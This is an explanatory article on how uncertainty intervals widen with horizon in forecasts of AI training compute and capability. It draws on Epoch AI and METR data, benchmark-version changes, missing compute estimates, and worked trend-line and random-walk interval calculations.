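# Horizon-dependent uncertainty intervals for forecasts of AI compute and capability

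## What a forecast interval for an AI trend claims

A forecast interval is a range of values that a forecaster expects to contain some future quantity, usually with a stated probability. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) give such intervals for the computation used to train a model, the amount of training data, and measures of what the model can do. Most of these forecasts extend a past trend. The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation used and the date being forecast, and the interval should usually widen as the horizon grows.

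Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, projected training compute forward from 2022. It estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10^28.67 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), with a range from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the central figure for 2030 is about 2,300 times GPT-4's compute, and the range runs from about 26 times to about 15,000 times. For 2025, the same projection gave 10^25.90 FLOP, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. The top of the range is about 6.5 times the bottom for 2025, and nearly 600 times the bottom for 2030.

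The 2030 range is harder to interpret. Epoch AI called its results "projections, not predictions" and attached no probability to the ranges in its table, though the accompanying chart shades two standard deviations around the median. The ranges came from 10,000 simulated paths. For each path, the simulation re-estimated the growth rates from a random resample of past models and drew a date at which growth would slow from the recent trend, doubling about every six months, to an older one, doubling about every 20 months. A return to the older trend can only slow growth, which is probably why the lower limit for 2030 is much further from the centre than the upper limit. Each path starts from the same 2022 value and runs smoothly, so the range reflects uncertainty about the trend but leaves out the chance that the record run of 2030 lands well above or below it.

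### Log scales, growth rates and doubling times

Training compute has grown so much that all but the last few years look flat on a linear axis. Forecasters therefore work with base-10 logarithms. Each unit on this scale is an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in OOM per year. A forecast of twice the true value and a forecast of half the true value have errors of the same size on this scale.

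Published growth rates come in several forms, and two formulas convert between them:

- growth rate in OOM per year = log10(yearly growth factor)
- doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ growth rate in OOM per year

Epoch AI found that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.61, so compute grew by 0.61 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Dividing 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, by this rate gives a doubling time of 0.49 years, or 5.9 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly factor, 3.7 to 4.6, converts to 0.57 to 0.66 OOM a year, or doubling times between 5.5 and 6.4 months. The ends of the interval swap in the last conversion because faster growth means a shorter doubling time. Some papers write growth as e^(gt); dividing g by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives OOM per year.

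An interval that is symmetric on the log scale is not symmetric in FLOP. For example, an interval of one order of magnitude either side of 10^28 FLOP runs from 10^27 to 10^29, so its upper limit is 9 × 10^28 FLOP above the centre and its lower limit is only 0.9 × 10^28 FLOP below it. The centre is the median, so the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower, and the mean outcome is above the median.

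### Prediction intervals, confidence intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown but fixed parameter, such as a growth rate. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers to keep the names apart because a future observation, unlike a parameter, is still random at the time of the forecast, so the probability statements differ. Many authors nonetheless write "CI" for both.

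The interval for a forecast can be much wider than the interval for the growth rate behind it. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the training cost of 124 systems. The fitted growth rate was 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.57. Converted to yearly growth factors, the top of that interval is about 1.3 times the bottom. Extended to the beginning of 2030, the same line gave a cost of $500 million, with a 90% interval from $90 million to $3 billion, where the top is about 33 times the bottom.

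Part of the gap comes from errors adding up over time. An error of 0.06 OOM a year over the seven years from the end of 2022 comes to 0.42 OOM, or a factor of 2.6 in either direction. The rest comes from uncertainty about the level of the trend line, since the dollar figures depend on assumptions such as how long a developer keeps its hardware. The researcher therefore trusted the growth forecast more than the dollar forecast. Even the wide interval is for an average milestone system, and an interval for one particular system would have to be wider to account for the scatter of systems around that average.

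The University of Texas at Austin's *Using Statistics* explains that a confidence interval for an average stays fairly reliable in large samples even when the individual errors do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A prediction interval is more fragile because it depends directly on the shape of the distribution of those errors, so a few extreme training runs can make it unreliable.

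Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given nominal level. About ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Rob Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports a test of this on data held back from the fitting. Nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weights recent observations more heavily than old ones, had coverage of only 71% to 87% in some cases. AI forecasts rarely allow such a test because there are so few outcomes. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, which puts the outcome for that year above the centre of the 2022 projection, but one outcome cannot establish whether the intervals were too narrow.

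The nominal level applies to one date at a time. Chatfield gives the example of a sales forecast with a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year, where the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. Similarly, if a chart of AI compute shows a 95% band from now to 2030 with correct coverage in each year, the chance that the path leaves the band at some point is greater than 5%.

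A forecast interval may also be conditional on things the forecaster has fixed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP under conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, each with an 80% interval. The intervals include uncertainty about hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and how compute is spread over models. They leave out uncertainty about investment, which each scenario fixes. The largest computing cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The central counts for 2030 are 61, 235 and 528 models, respectively. The median scenario's 80% applies only if investment follows the median path, so it can't be read as the overall probability that the actual count will fall within that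 interval.

Some ranges don't assign a probability to any outcome. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the supply of AI chips would permit a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. This range is an estimate of what would be feasible and doesn't account for whether a developer would pay for such a run.

### The series that forecasters extend

Training compute is the total FLOP in a model's training run. Developers seldom publish it, so researchers usually estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they ran and what fraction of that speed the developer achieved. Each entry in a compute series is therefore an estimate with its own error.

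Training data is usually measured in tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text before training. The token count comes from developers' technical reports if they disclose it and is otherwise inferred. This count is easily confused with the stock of available text. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and projects that it will grow by 50% by 2030. That is 0.18 OOM over the period, while training compute has been growing by about 0.6 OOM per year.

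Capability has no natural unit, but two constructed measures have become common. One is the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and METR records their times, though some tasks, especially long ones, have only estimated times. The AI system then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures human labour, and METR warns against reading it as the time a system can work alone. It also depends heavily on the kind of task, and time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times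 shorter.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated this interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The upper limit is about eleven times the lower one, even though METR was measuring an existing model. A forecast of a later model's time horizon includes this measurement uncertainty and adds more.

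The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A statistical model places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no interval. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, so forecasters extrapolate the score itself rather than its logarithm. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

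### Where forecast errors come from

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error, though other authors' lists differ slightly. A confidence interval usually includes one of the five, the error in estimated parameters. For AI trends, it helps to count measurement error separately, as a sixth source.

| Source of error | What happens | With a longer forecast horizon |
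|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Individual models land above or below the trend | Stays about the same |
| Estimated parameters | The fitted level and growth rate differ from the true ones | Grows, because a growth-rate error adds up each year |
| Accumulating shocks | A surprise shifts the series, and later values continue from the new level | Grows |
| Measurement error | The recorded value differs from the true one | Stays about the same in a single record; grows if it distorts the fitted growth rate |
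| Wrong curve | The true path bends where the fitted one is straight | Usually grows, often fast |
| Changed process | The growth rate itself changes after the last observation | Grows, since a change has more time to occur and to take effect |

Scatter and accumulating shocks can look alike in a short series. An unusually large model is scatter if the next record falls back to the old trend line. A chip shortage that delays every later training run by half a year is a shock that permanently shifts the series. Formulas for interval width differ mainly in which of these they are based on. Chatfield notes that forecast errors grow with the horizon for nearly all methods, because the errors of successive periods accumulate.

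The error in estimated parameters depends strongly on how much history the fit uses. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute growth of notable models is 3.7 to 4.6 times a year with data from 2010 on, and 1.5 to 11.8 times a year with data from February 2022 on. After five years of growth at these rates, the fast and slow ends of the interval differ by a factor of 3 with the longer history and about 30,000 with the shorter one. Chatfield regards parameter error as minor in large samples but not with fewer than about 50 observations, particularly for forecasting models with many parameters and for long horizons. A series of yearly compute records since 2010 has fewer than 20 observations.

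Including or excluding a few data points can also change a forecast. Epoch AI estimated recent growth among the ten largest models at 4.2 times a year after leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two old game-playing systems with exceptionally large training runs. With them included, the best-fitting curve gave 3.3 times a year. After five years, forecasts based on those two rates differ by a factor of 3.3, which is as large as the whole 90% interval from the long history above.

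Past data are often not enough to choose between curves, and curves that fit the past about equally well can diverge quickly afterwards. Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate, a change of rate, a sudden jump and a hyperbolic curve (on which growth keeps accelerating) to the notable models. It found none of the alternatives reliably better than constant growth, but still could not rule out an acceleration. METR gives an extreme example from the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group. Changing one parameter, which sets how sharply the growth of time horizons accelerates, can move the forecast arrival of the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

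The chance that the underlying process will change is the hardest source of uncertainty to quantify, because the trend is fitted only to observations from before the change. For Epoch AI's 2022 projection, the forecasters gave a weight of 75% to a scenario in which fast growth lasted about eight more years, 20% to one with about twelve and 5% to one with about eighteen. They offered these weights as best guesses and published the code so that readers could substitute their own, which would give a different interval for 2030 from the same data.

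## Choosing the series and recording its errors

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster has to decide which models belong in the series, how to date them and how precisely each value is known. These decisions affect the growth rate and how much scatter the series appears to have.

### Which models to include

A series of all notable models includes small and specialised systems as well as the largest ones, so its scatter is wide. An interval fitted to it suits forecasts of a typical notable model. A series of record-setters, in which each model used more compute than any before it, suits forecasts of the largest training run. Its scatter looks much smaller because the selection removes every model that fell short of the existing record.

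Records aren't an independent sample, since each one must exceed the last. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute that the trend predicts. If compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, the trend takes about 20 months to catch up, and until then no ordinary model can enter the series. The usual regression formulas assume that deviations from the trend are independent, so they can give standard errors that are too small for a series of records. The problem gets worse if the forecaster fills the gap by repeating the old record each year, because one unusual model then counts several times.

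Measurement error also affects which models appear to set records. A model whose value researchers overestimate is more likely to pass the previous record, so recorded maxima are too high on average. It may also be unclear whether a model belongs in the series. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released a few weeks later. A series of record-setters that omits Opus 5.5 therefore has a 28% chance of leaving out a true record.

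Yearly maxima give evenly spaced data, but they depend on how many models appear each year. Suppose, for example, that each year's models are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The largest of five models is then 1.16 OOM above the mean on average, and the largest of 20 is 1.87 OOM above it. If the number of models rises from five to 20 over eight years, the maxima grow about 0.09 OOM a year faster than the mean. The standard deviation of the maximum also falls, from 0.67 OOM to 0.53 OOM.

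Dates need a consistent rule too. Most series use release dates, but a developer may finish training a model months before releasing it. If the trend rises 0.6 OOM a year, a six-month delay shifts a model by 0.3 OOM relative to it. A delay that is the same for every model changes the trend line's level but not its slope, while a delay that varies adds scatter.

A series for one developer avoids some differences in practice between companies, but it has fewer points and may behave differently from the whole field. Forecasters also have to decide whether to include unreleased models. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that recent progress on a benchmark index Anthropic uses was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had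 earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models in its own analysis.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the choice between public and internal models also changes the shape of the trend. He thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, which could describe the public models alone. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A forecast based only on public models can still be reproducible, but it applies only to public releases.

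### Missing compute estimates

A regression of capability on training compute needs models for which both values exist. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, counted these models in public records up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters. Costa took compute estimates mainly from Epoch AI and time horizons from METR, and found both for only seven systems.

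| Available values | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Whether a value is missing therefore depends on the developer's disclosure policy and the release date, both of which are related to capability. Epoch AI staff suggested in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute figures are scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. They also said that they prioritize evaluating frontier models, so coverage of smaller models is patchier.

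Missing values might not bias the fitted slope if capability depended on compute in the same way for the missing systems as for the seven observed ones, though the slope would be imprecise. Even then, the forecaster would be extrapolating to the compute of current systems before extrapolating to any future date. With only seven points and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval also extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the centre, compared with 1.96 in a large sample.

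Leaving systems out biases the regression if their capability relates to compute differently. For example, recent closed models may achieve more per unit of compute because their developers have better algorithms. A regression without them would then predict too little capability at high compute, and its residual scatter would be too small. Even among the seven included systems, newer ones differ from older ones in data, algorithms and the computation they use when answering, so the slope can't be attributed to training compute alone.

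A forecaster can avoid the missing values by regressing capability on release date, which Costa accepts may be useful. If the question requires compute, the forecaster can instead assign each missing value a wide range and refit the regression with values drawn from those ranges. This shows how strongly the estimated slope depends on the guesses, though it won't recover the true slope.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint with an incomplete sample. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records that the planned analysis needed, and lists four known systems from before the cutoff that the sample omits. In the sample, 19 of 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, but this share may differ in the field as a whole. The audit also leaves out developers' private records, which may be much more complete.

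A dataset with many rows may still contain little independent evidence. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which matches a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each of the 26 systems METR measured. METR cautions that a system's two horizons aren't fully independent because both come from the same two-parameter curve. All 52 results also share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in the task suite would affect them together.

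### Changes of benchmark version

METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0, its original version, with Time Horizon 1.1. Putting old and new values in the same column is safe only if they measure capability on the same scale. Costa tested this with seven systems that METR had measured on both versions, by fitting the line

log2(new time horizon) = α + β × log2(old time horizon).

If β equals 1, the new values differ from the old ones by a constant factor, and both versions have the same growth rate. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At the central estimate, a tenfold increase on the old version corresponds to a 16-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months. A series that switches versions partway could therefore appear to accelerate because the measurement changed.

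Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so the result does not depend on any single system. The estimate is still uncertain because the regression treats the old time horizons as exact. Random error in them would pull the slope towards zero, and errors common to both versions could distort it differently. Costa notes that a regression allowing for errors on both axes would be preferable.

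Costa also calculated the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. With seven systems, the test had 80% power only if the slope differed from 1 by about 0.25. At the observed difference of 0.206, the power was 63%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 31 systems, assuming the same noise and spread of old scores. A small comparison that finds no difference between versions is therefore weak evidence that they are interchangeable.

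The answer can also depend on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer options. The slope was 0.976 when both scores were converted to log odds, 1.312 when they were left as percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds slope is close to 1, which suggests a constant shift between the tests, but the slope on the logarithmic scale does not suggest one.

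The simplest remedy is to use a single version throughout. METR has fitted Time Horizon 1.1 curves to 20 systems, from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex, so a forecaster can drop the older version's values for this period. If no common version exists, the forecast needs to include uncertainty about how scores on the two versions relate. Testing the same systems on both versions would reduce that uncertainty, particularly if those systems span the full range of old scores.

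### How METR's intervals arise

METR described its calculation for Time Horizon 1.1 in March 2026. The suite had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system typically attempted each task eight times. The model for the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the slope in Costa's comparison. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

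The bootstrap then repeats the fit on resampled data:

1. Draw task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task.
3. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record h.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the recorded values.

The resulting interval reflects chance in which tasks were selected and in how the attempts turned out. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The interval doesn't account for errors in the recorded task lengths or uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

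METR bootstraps each system separately, although all systems face the same tasks. If the suite happens to include unusually easy long tasks, several strong systems will look better at once. METR therefore expects comparisons between systems to be somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. A shared error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but one that affects only the newest systems changes the slope.

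The correction of 3 March 2026 was of the second kind. METR's earlier fit penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. Removing the penalty reduced recent systems' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, or about 0.1 OOM, and had a smaller effect on earlier language models.

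### Why the newest systems are hard to measure

Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a system succeeds at most of the available tasks, few observations show where its success rate falls below 50%, so its estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there can force a shallower fit, which raises the estimate.

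Recorded task lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks, where most of them are estimates. METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates on average, because tasks with large upward errors are more likely to end up among the longest.

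METR tested how much these problems affected Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

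In the second row, the altered data describe strictly better performance, yet the estimated time horizon falls by three hours. The estimate based on private tasks is lower almost entirely because it excludes RE-Bench, five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The noise adjustment is the least certain of these calculations. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured the effect and extrapolated back to zero noise, but it could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

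METR found that reasonable alternative choices generally produced estimates inside its confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the intervals for individual systems but less so for a trend, because most of the alternatives reduced the newest time horizons and changed older ones less, which would lower the estimated growth rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a METR update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The 30-hour limit therefore applies to the suite as it stood in March. The longer tasks should help to constrain the curves, but their lengths are also estimates, and a forecaster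 needs to link the new results to Time Horizon 1.1 before combining the two.

### The Bayesian revision of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI faces similar problems, although it draws on 41 benchmarks. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch AI calculates the ECI. The earlier method was frequentist, meaning it treated each model's capability as a fixed unknown number. The Bayesian method gives a probability distribution for each capability, based on benchmark scores and prior assumptions.

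Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the new model. A system's expected score on a benchmark is

μ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Actual scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark, so a noisy benchmark has less influence on the result. The published score is the mean of the distribution for C, and the 90% credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

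The distributions also allow direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 72% for Opus 5.5. They report that the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but individual scores can differ more between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress. New benchmark results may account for part of the difference.

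The new intervals are relative to the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), so any error in the estimated gap between them affects all the other scores. If the estimated gap were 5% too small, a model at 170 would appear about one point too high, and the measured growth rate would be about 5% too high. Separate standard errors don't capture this shared error, so the forecaster would need the joint distribution of all the scores, or at least draws from it.

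Saturated benchmarks remain a problem because ordinary noise in their scores can hide a large difference in capability. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Its expected score rises from 25% to 72% between 140 and 150 ECI points, but only from about 96% to 99% between 160 and 170. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how using questions of varied rather than similar difficulty lets a test measure a wider range of capability, but less precisely.

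Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, but then keeps the model's other scores, including perfect ones. The beta distribution that describes the scatter can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records those scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this cap affects the results. The problem should be greatest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. The credible intervals don't include uncertainty about the cap.

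The choice of benchmarks also matters. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra led the general index at the time, but a forecaster interested in software engineering would have recorded a different leader. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the general record with 174 points.

### What the data table should contain

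A table with only names, dates and values loses most of this information. A usable one has the model's name and at least these six columns:

| Column | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Value | The estimate on the scale of the fit, such as log10 FLOP, log10 minutes or ECI points |
| Standard error | The measurement error on the same scale, with the original interval limits if it is lopsided |
| Date | The release date, or the end of training if it is available for every model |
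| Version | The task suite or benchmark edition, the method of calculation and the date of download |
| Source | Who made the measurement, and whether the value is measured, disclosed or inferred |
| Reason for inclusion | The rule that admits the model, such as "record at release", and any exception |

If the source gives only an interval, the forecaster can approximate the standard error by dividing the interval's width on the chosen scale by 3.92 for a 95% interval or 3.29 for a 90% interval. METR's original 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, is 1.05 OOM wide, which gives a standard error of 0.27 OOM. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is below the middle of the interval, even on a log scale. The lower half alone implies a standard error of 0.22 OOM and the upper half 0.32 OOM, so the table should keep both limits.

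These standard errors let a later fit separate measurement error from the scatter among the models. A missing compute estimate should stay in the table as a blank with the reason noted, because deleting the row would hide which kinds of model the regression leaves out.

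## Baseline intervals from trend lines and random walks

The simplest way to put an interval around a forecast is to assume a model for the noise in the series and calculate how far that noise could move the outcome. Two common baselines are a fixed straight line with values scattered around it, and a random walk with drift, in which each year's value starts from the previous year's, so a surprise carries over into every later year. Neither is new, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) found that time-series methods remained popular in the 25 studies of trend extrapolation it reviewed.

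On a log scale, the trend line and the random walk both extend a constant average growth rate. Their central forecasts are often close, but their intervals differ greatly after a few years. An invented series of nine annual values shows by how much. Each value is the log10 compute of that year's largest training run, with mean growth of 0.65 OOM a year and a noise standard deviation of 0.3 OOM.

### The interval around a trend line

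Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to n yearly values by least squares. The residuals are the distances between the values and the line, and s is their standard deviation, calculated by dividing the sum of their squares by n − 2 and taking the square root. The variance of the prediction error for a new value in year x0 is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx],

where x̄ is the average of the years in the data and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄.

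The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter of the new value around the line. More data can't reduce this term, so a prediction interval never shrinks to zero. The 1/n is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the middle of the data. The last term comes from uncertainty in the slope. A slope error has no effect at the middle of the data, and its effect grows in proportion to the distance from there, so the variance it adds grows with the square of that distance.

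The interval's limits are the central forecast plus or minus a multiplier times the square root of this variance. As Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, because the forecaster has to estimate the scatter as well as the line.

In the example series, the years run from 1 to 9, so x̄ is 5 and Sxx is 60. One year after the last value, x0 is 10 and the terms in the brackets are 1, 0.11 and 0.42. They sum to 1.53, which gives a standard error of 0.3 × √1.53 = 0.37 OOM. The multiplier for a 90% interval with seven degrees of freedom is 1.895, so the half-width is 0.70 OOM, or a factor of 5.0 in either direction. Four years after the last value, the slope term rises to 1.07 and the sum to 2.18, so the half-width is 0.84 OOM, or a factor of 6.9.

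The noise is 0.3 OOM in every year, so all of this widening comes from uncertainty in the slope. The slope's standard error is 0.3/√60 = 0.039 OOM a year. A date four years after the last value is eight years from the middle of the data, so the slope contributes a standard error of 0.31 OOM. A longer history reduces this contribution quickly. With 18 yearly values and the same scatter, the half-width at four years would be 0.61 OOM.

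If the forecaster knew the line exactly, the interval would be 0.49 OOM either side of the centre at every horizon, from next year to 2050. According to notes from Southern Methodist University, most economists consider such intervals too optimistic because, in their experience, outcomes fall outside them far too often, especially at long horizons.

The formula depends on conditions that a forecast of AI compute may not meet. Penn State lists a linear relationship and independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, and adds that the new point should be within the scope of the model. A future year is outside the range of the data, so the forecaster has to assume that the line continues. If the variance changes over time, a single s is wrong for at least some years.

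Independence is the condition that most affects interval width at long horizons. It means that a shock in one period has no effect on later ones, which is implausible if, for example, a developer has built a computing cluster that it will use again.

### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's unit cost as a random walk with drift. The same model can describe log compute:

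y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the value in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Because y does not revert to an earlier path, its value after τ years is its current value plus τμ plus the sum of τ shocks.

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The central forecast is the latest value plus τ times this estimate. Farmer and Lafond derive the variance of its error as follows:

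1. The future shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their sum has variance τK².
2. The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². This part of the error therefore has variance τ²K²/m.
3. The past shocks, which determine the error in the drift, are independent of the future ones. The two variances therefore add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

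The sum of shocks alone would widen the interval with the square root of the forecast horizon, so quadrupling the horizon would double the width. The drift error alone would widen it in direct proportion to the horizon. The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the history, at τ = m. In the example series, nine values give eight changes, so m is 8. At one year the shocks contribute 1 and the drift error 0.125 to the sum in brackets, and at four years they contribute 4 and 2.

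For the random walk, more history reduces only the drift error. With 17 changes instead of eight, the 90% half-width at four years would fall from 1.39 to 1.16 OOM. Even a forecaster who knew μ and K exactly would need a half-width of 0.99 OOM. For the trend line, the error that grows with the horizon comes entirely from estimation, so enough data removes it.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from only eight changes. If their standard deviation is 0.3 OOM, a 90% confidence interval for the true K runs from 0.21 to 0.54. The forecast error divided by the estimated K has heavier tails than a normal distribution, because the estimate will sometimes be much too small. Farmer and Lafond show that this ratio, divided by √(τ + τ²/m), follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With m = 8, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.895, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution,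 so the interval is 15% wider. With five changes, the multiplier is 2.132. With three, the t distribution has infinite variance.

The estimated drift also depends on only two data points. It is the average of the changes, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by m. If the latest value in the example series is 0.3 OOM too high, the forecast starts 0.3 OOM too high and its drift is 0.0375 OOM a year too high, which makes the four-year forecast 0.45 OOM too high. The same error would raise the trend-line forecast by only 0.19 OOM, because the line averages over all nine values.

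### The two intervals for the example series

The table gives 90% half-widths in OOM, with the corresponding factors in brackets. It uses 0.3 for both the trend line's residual standard deviation s and the standard deviation K of the random walk's yearly shocks.

| Forecast horizon | Trend line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.70 (×5.0) | 0.60 (×4.0) |
| 2 years | 0.74 (×5.5) | 0.90 (×7.9) |
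| 4 years | 0.84 (×6.9) | 1.39 (×25) |
| 8 years | 1.07 (×12) | 2.27 (×190) |

At 0.65 OOM a year, the central forecast for four years ahead is 2.6 OOM above the latest value, or about 400 times as much compute. If the latest value is on the trend line, the 90% interval is 58 to 2,700 times that value for the trend line and 16 to 9,800 times for the random walk. If the latest value is above the line, the central forecasts also differ, because only the random walk starts from that value.

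One year ahead, the trend line's lower limit in the table is 0.05 OOM below the latest value. This is possible if the forecast is for the largest run of each year, since next year's could be smaller than this year's. But the largest run to date can't shrink, so a forecaster who uses running records would have to cut off the part of the interval below the current record, which is included because the interval assumes normally distributed noise.

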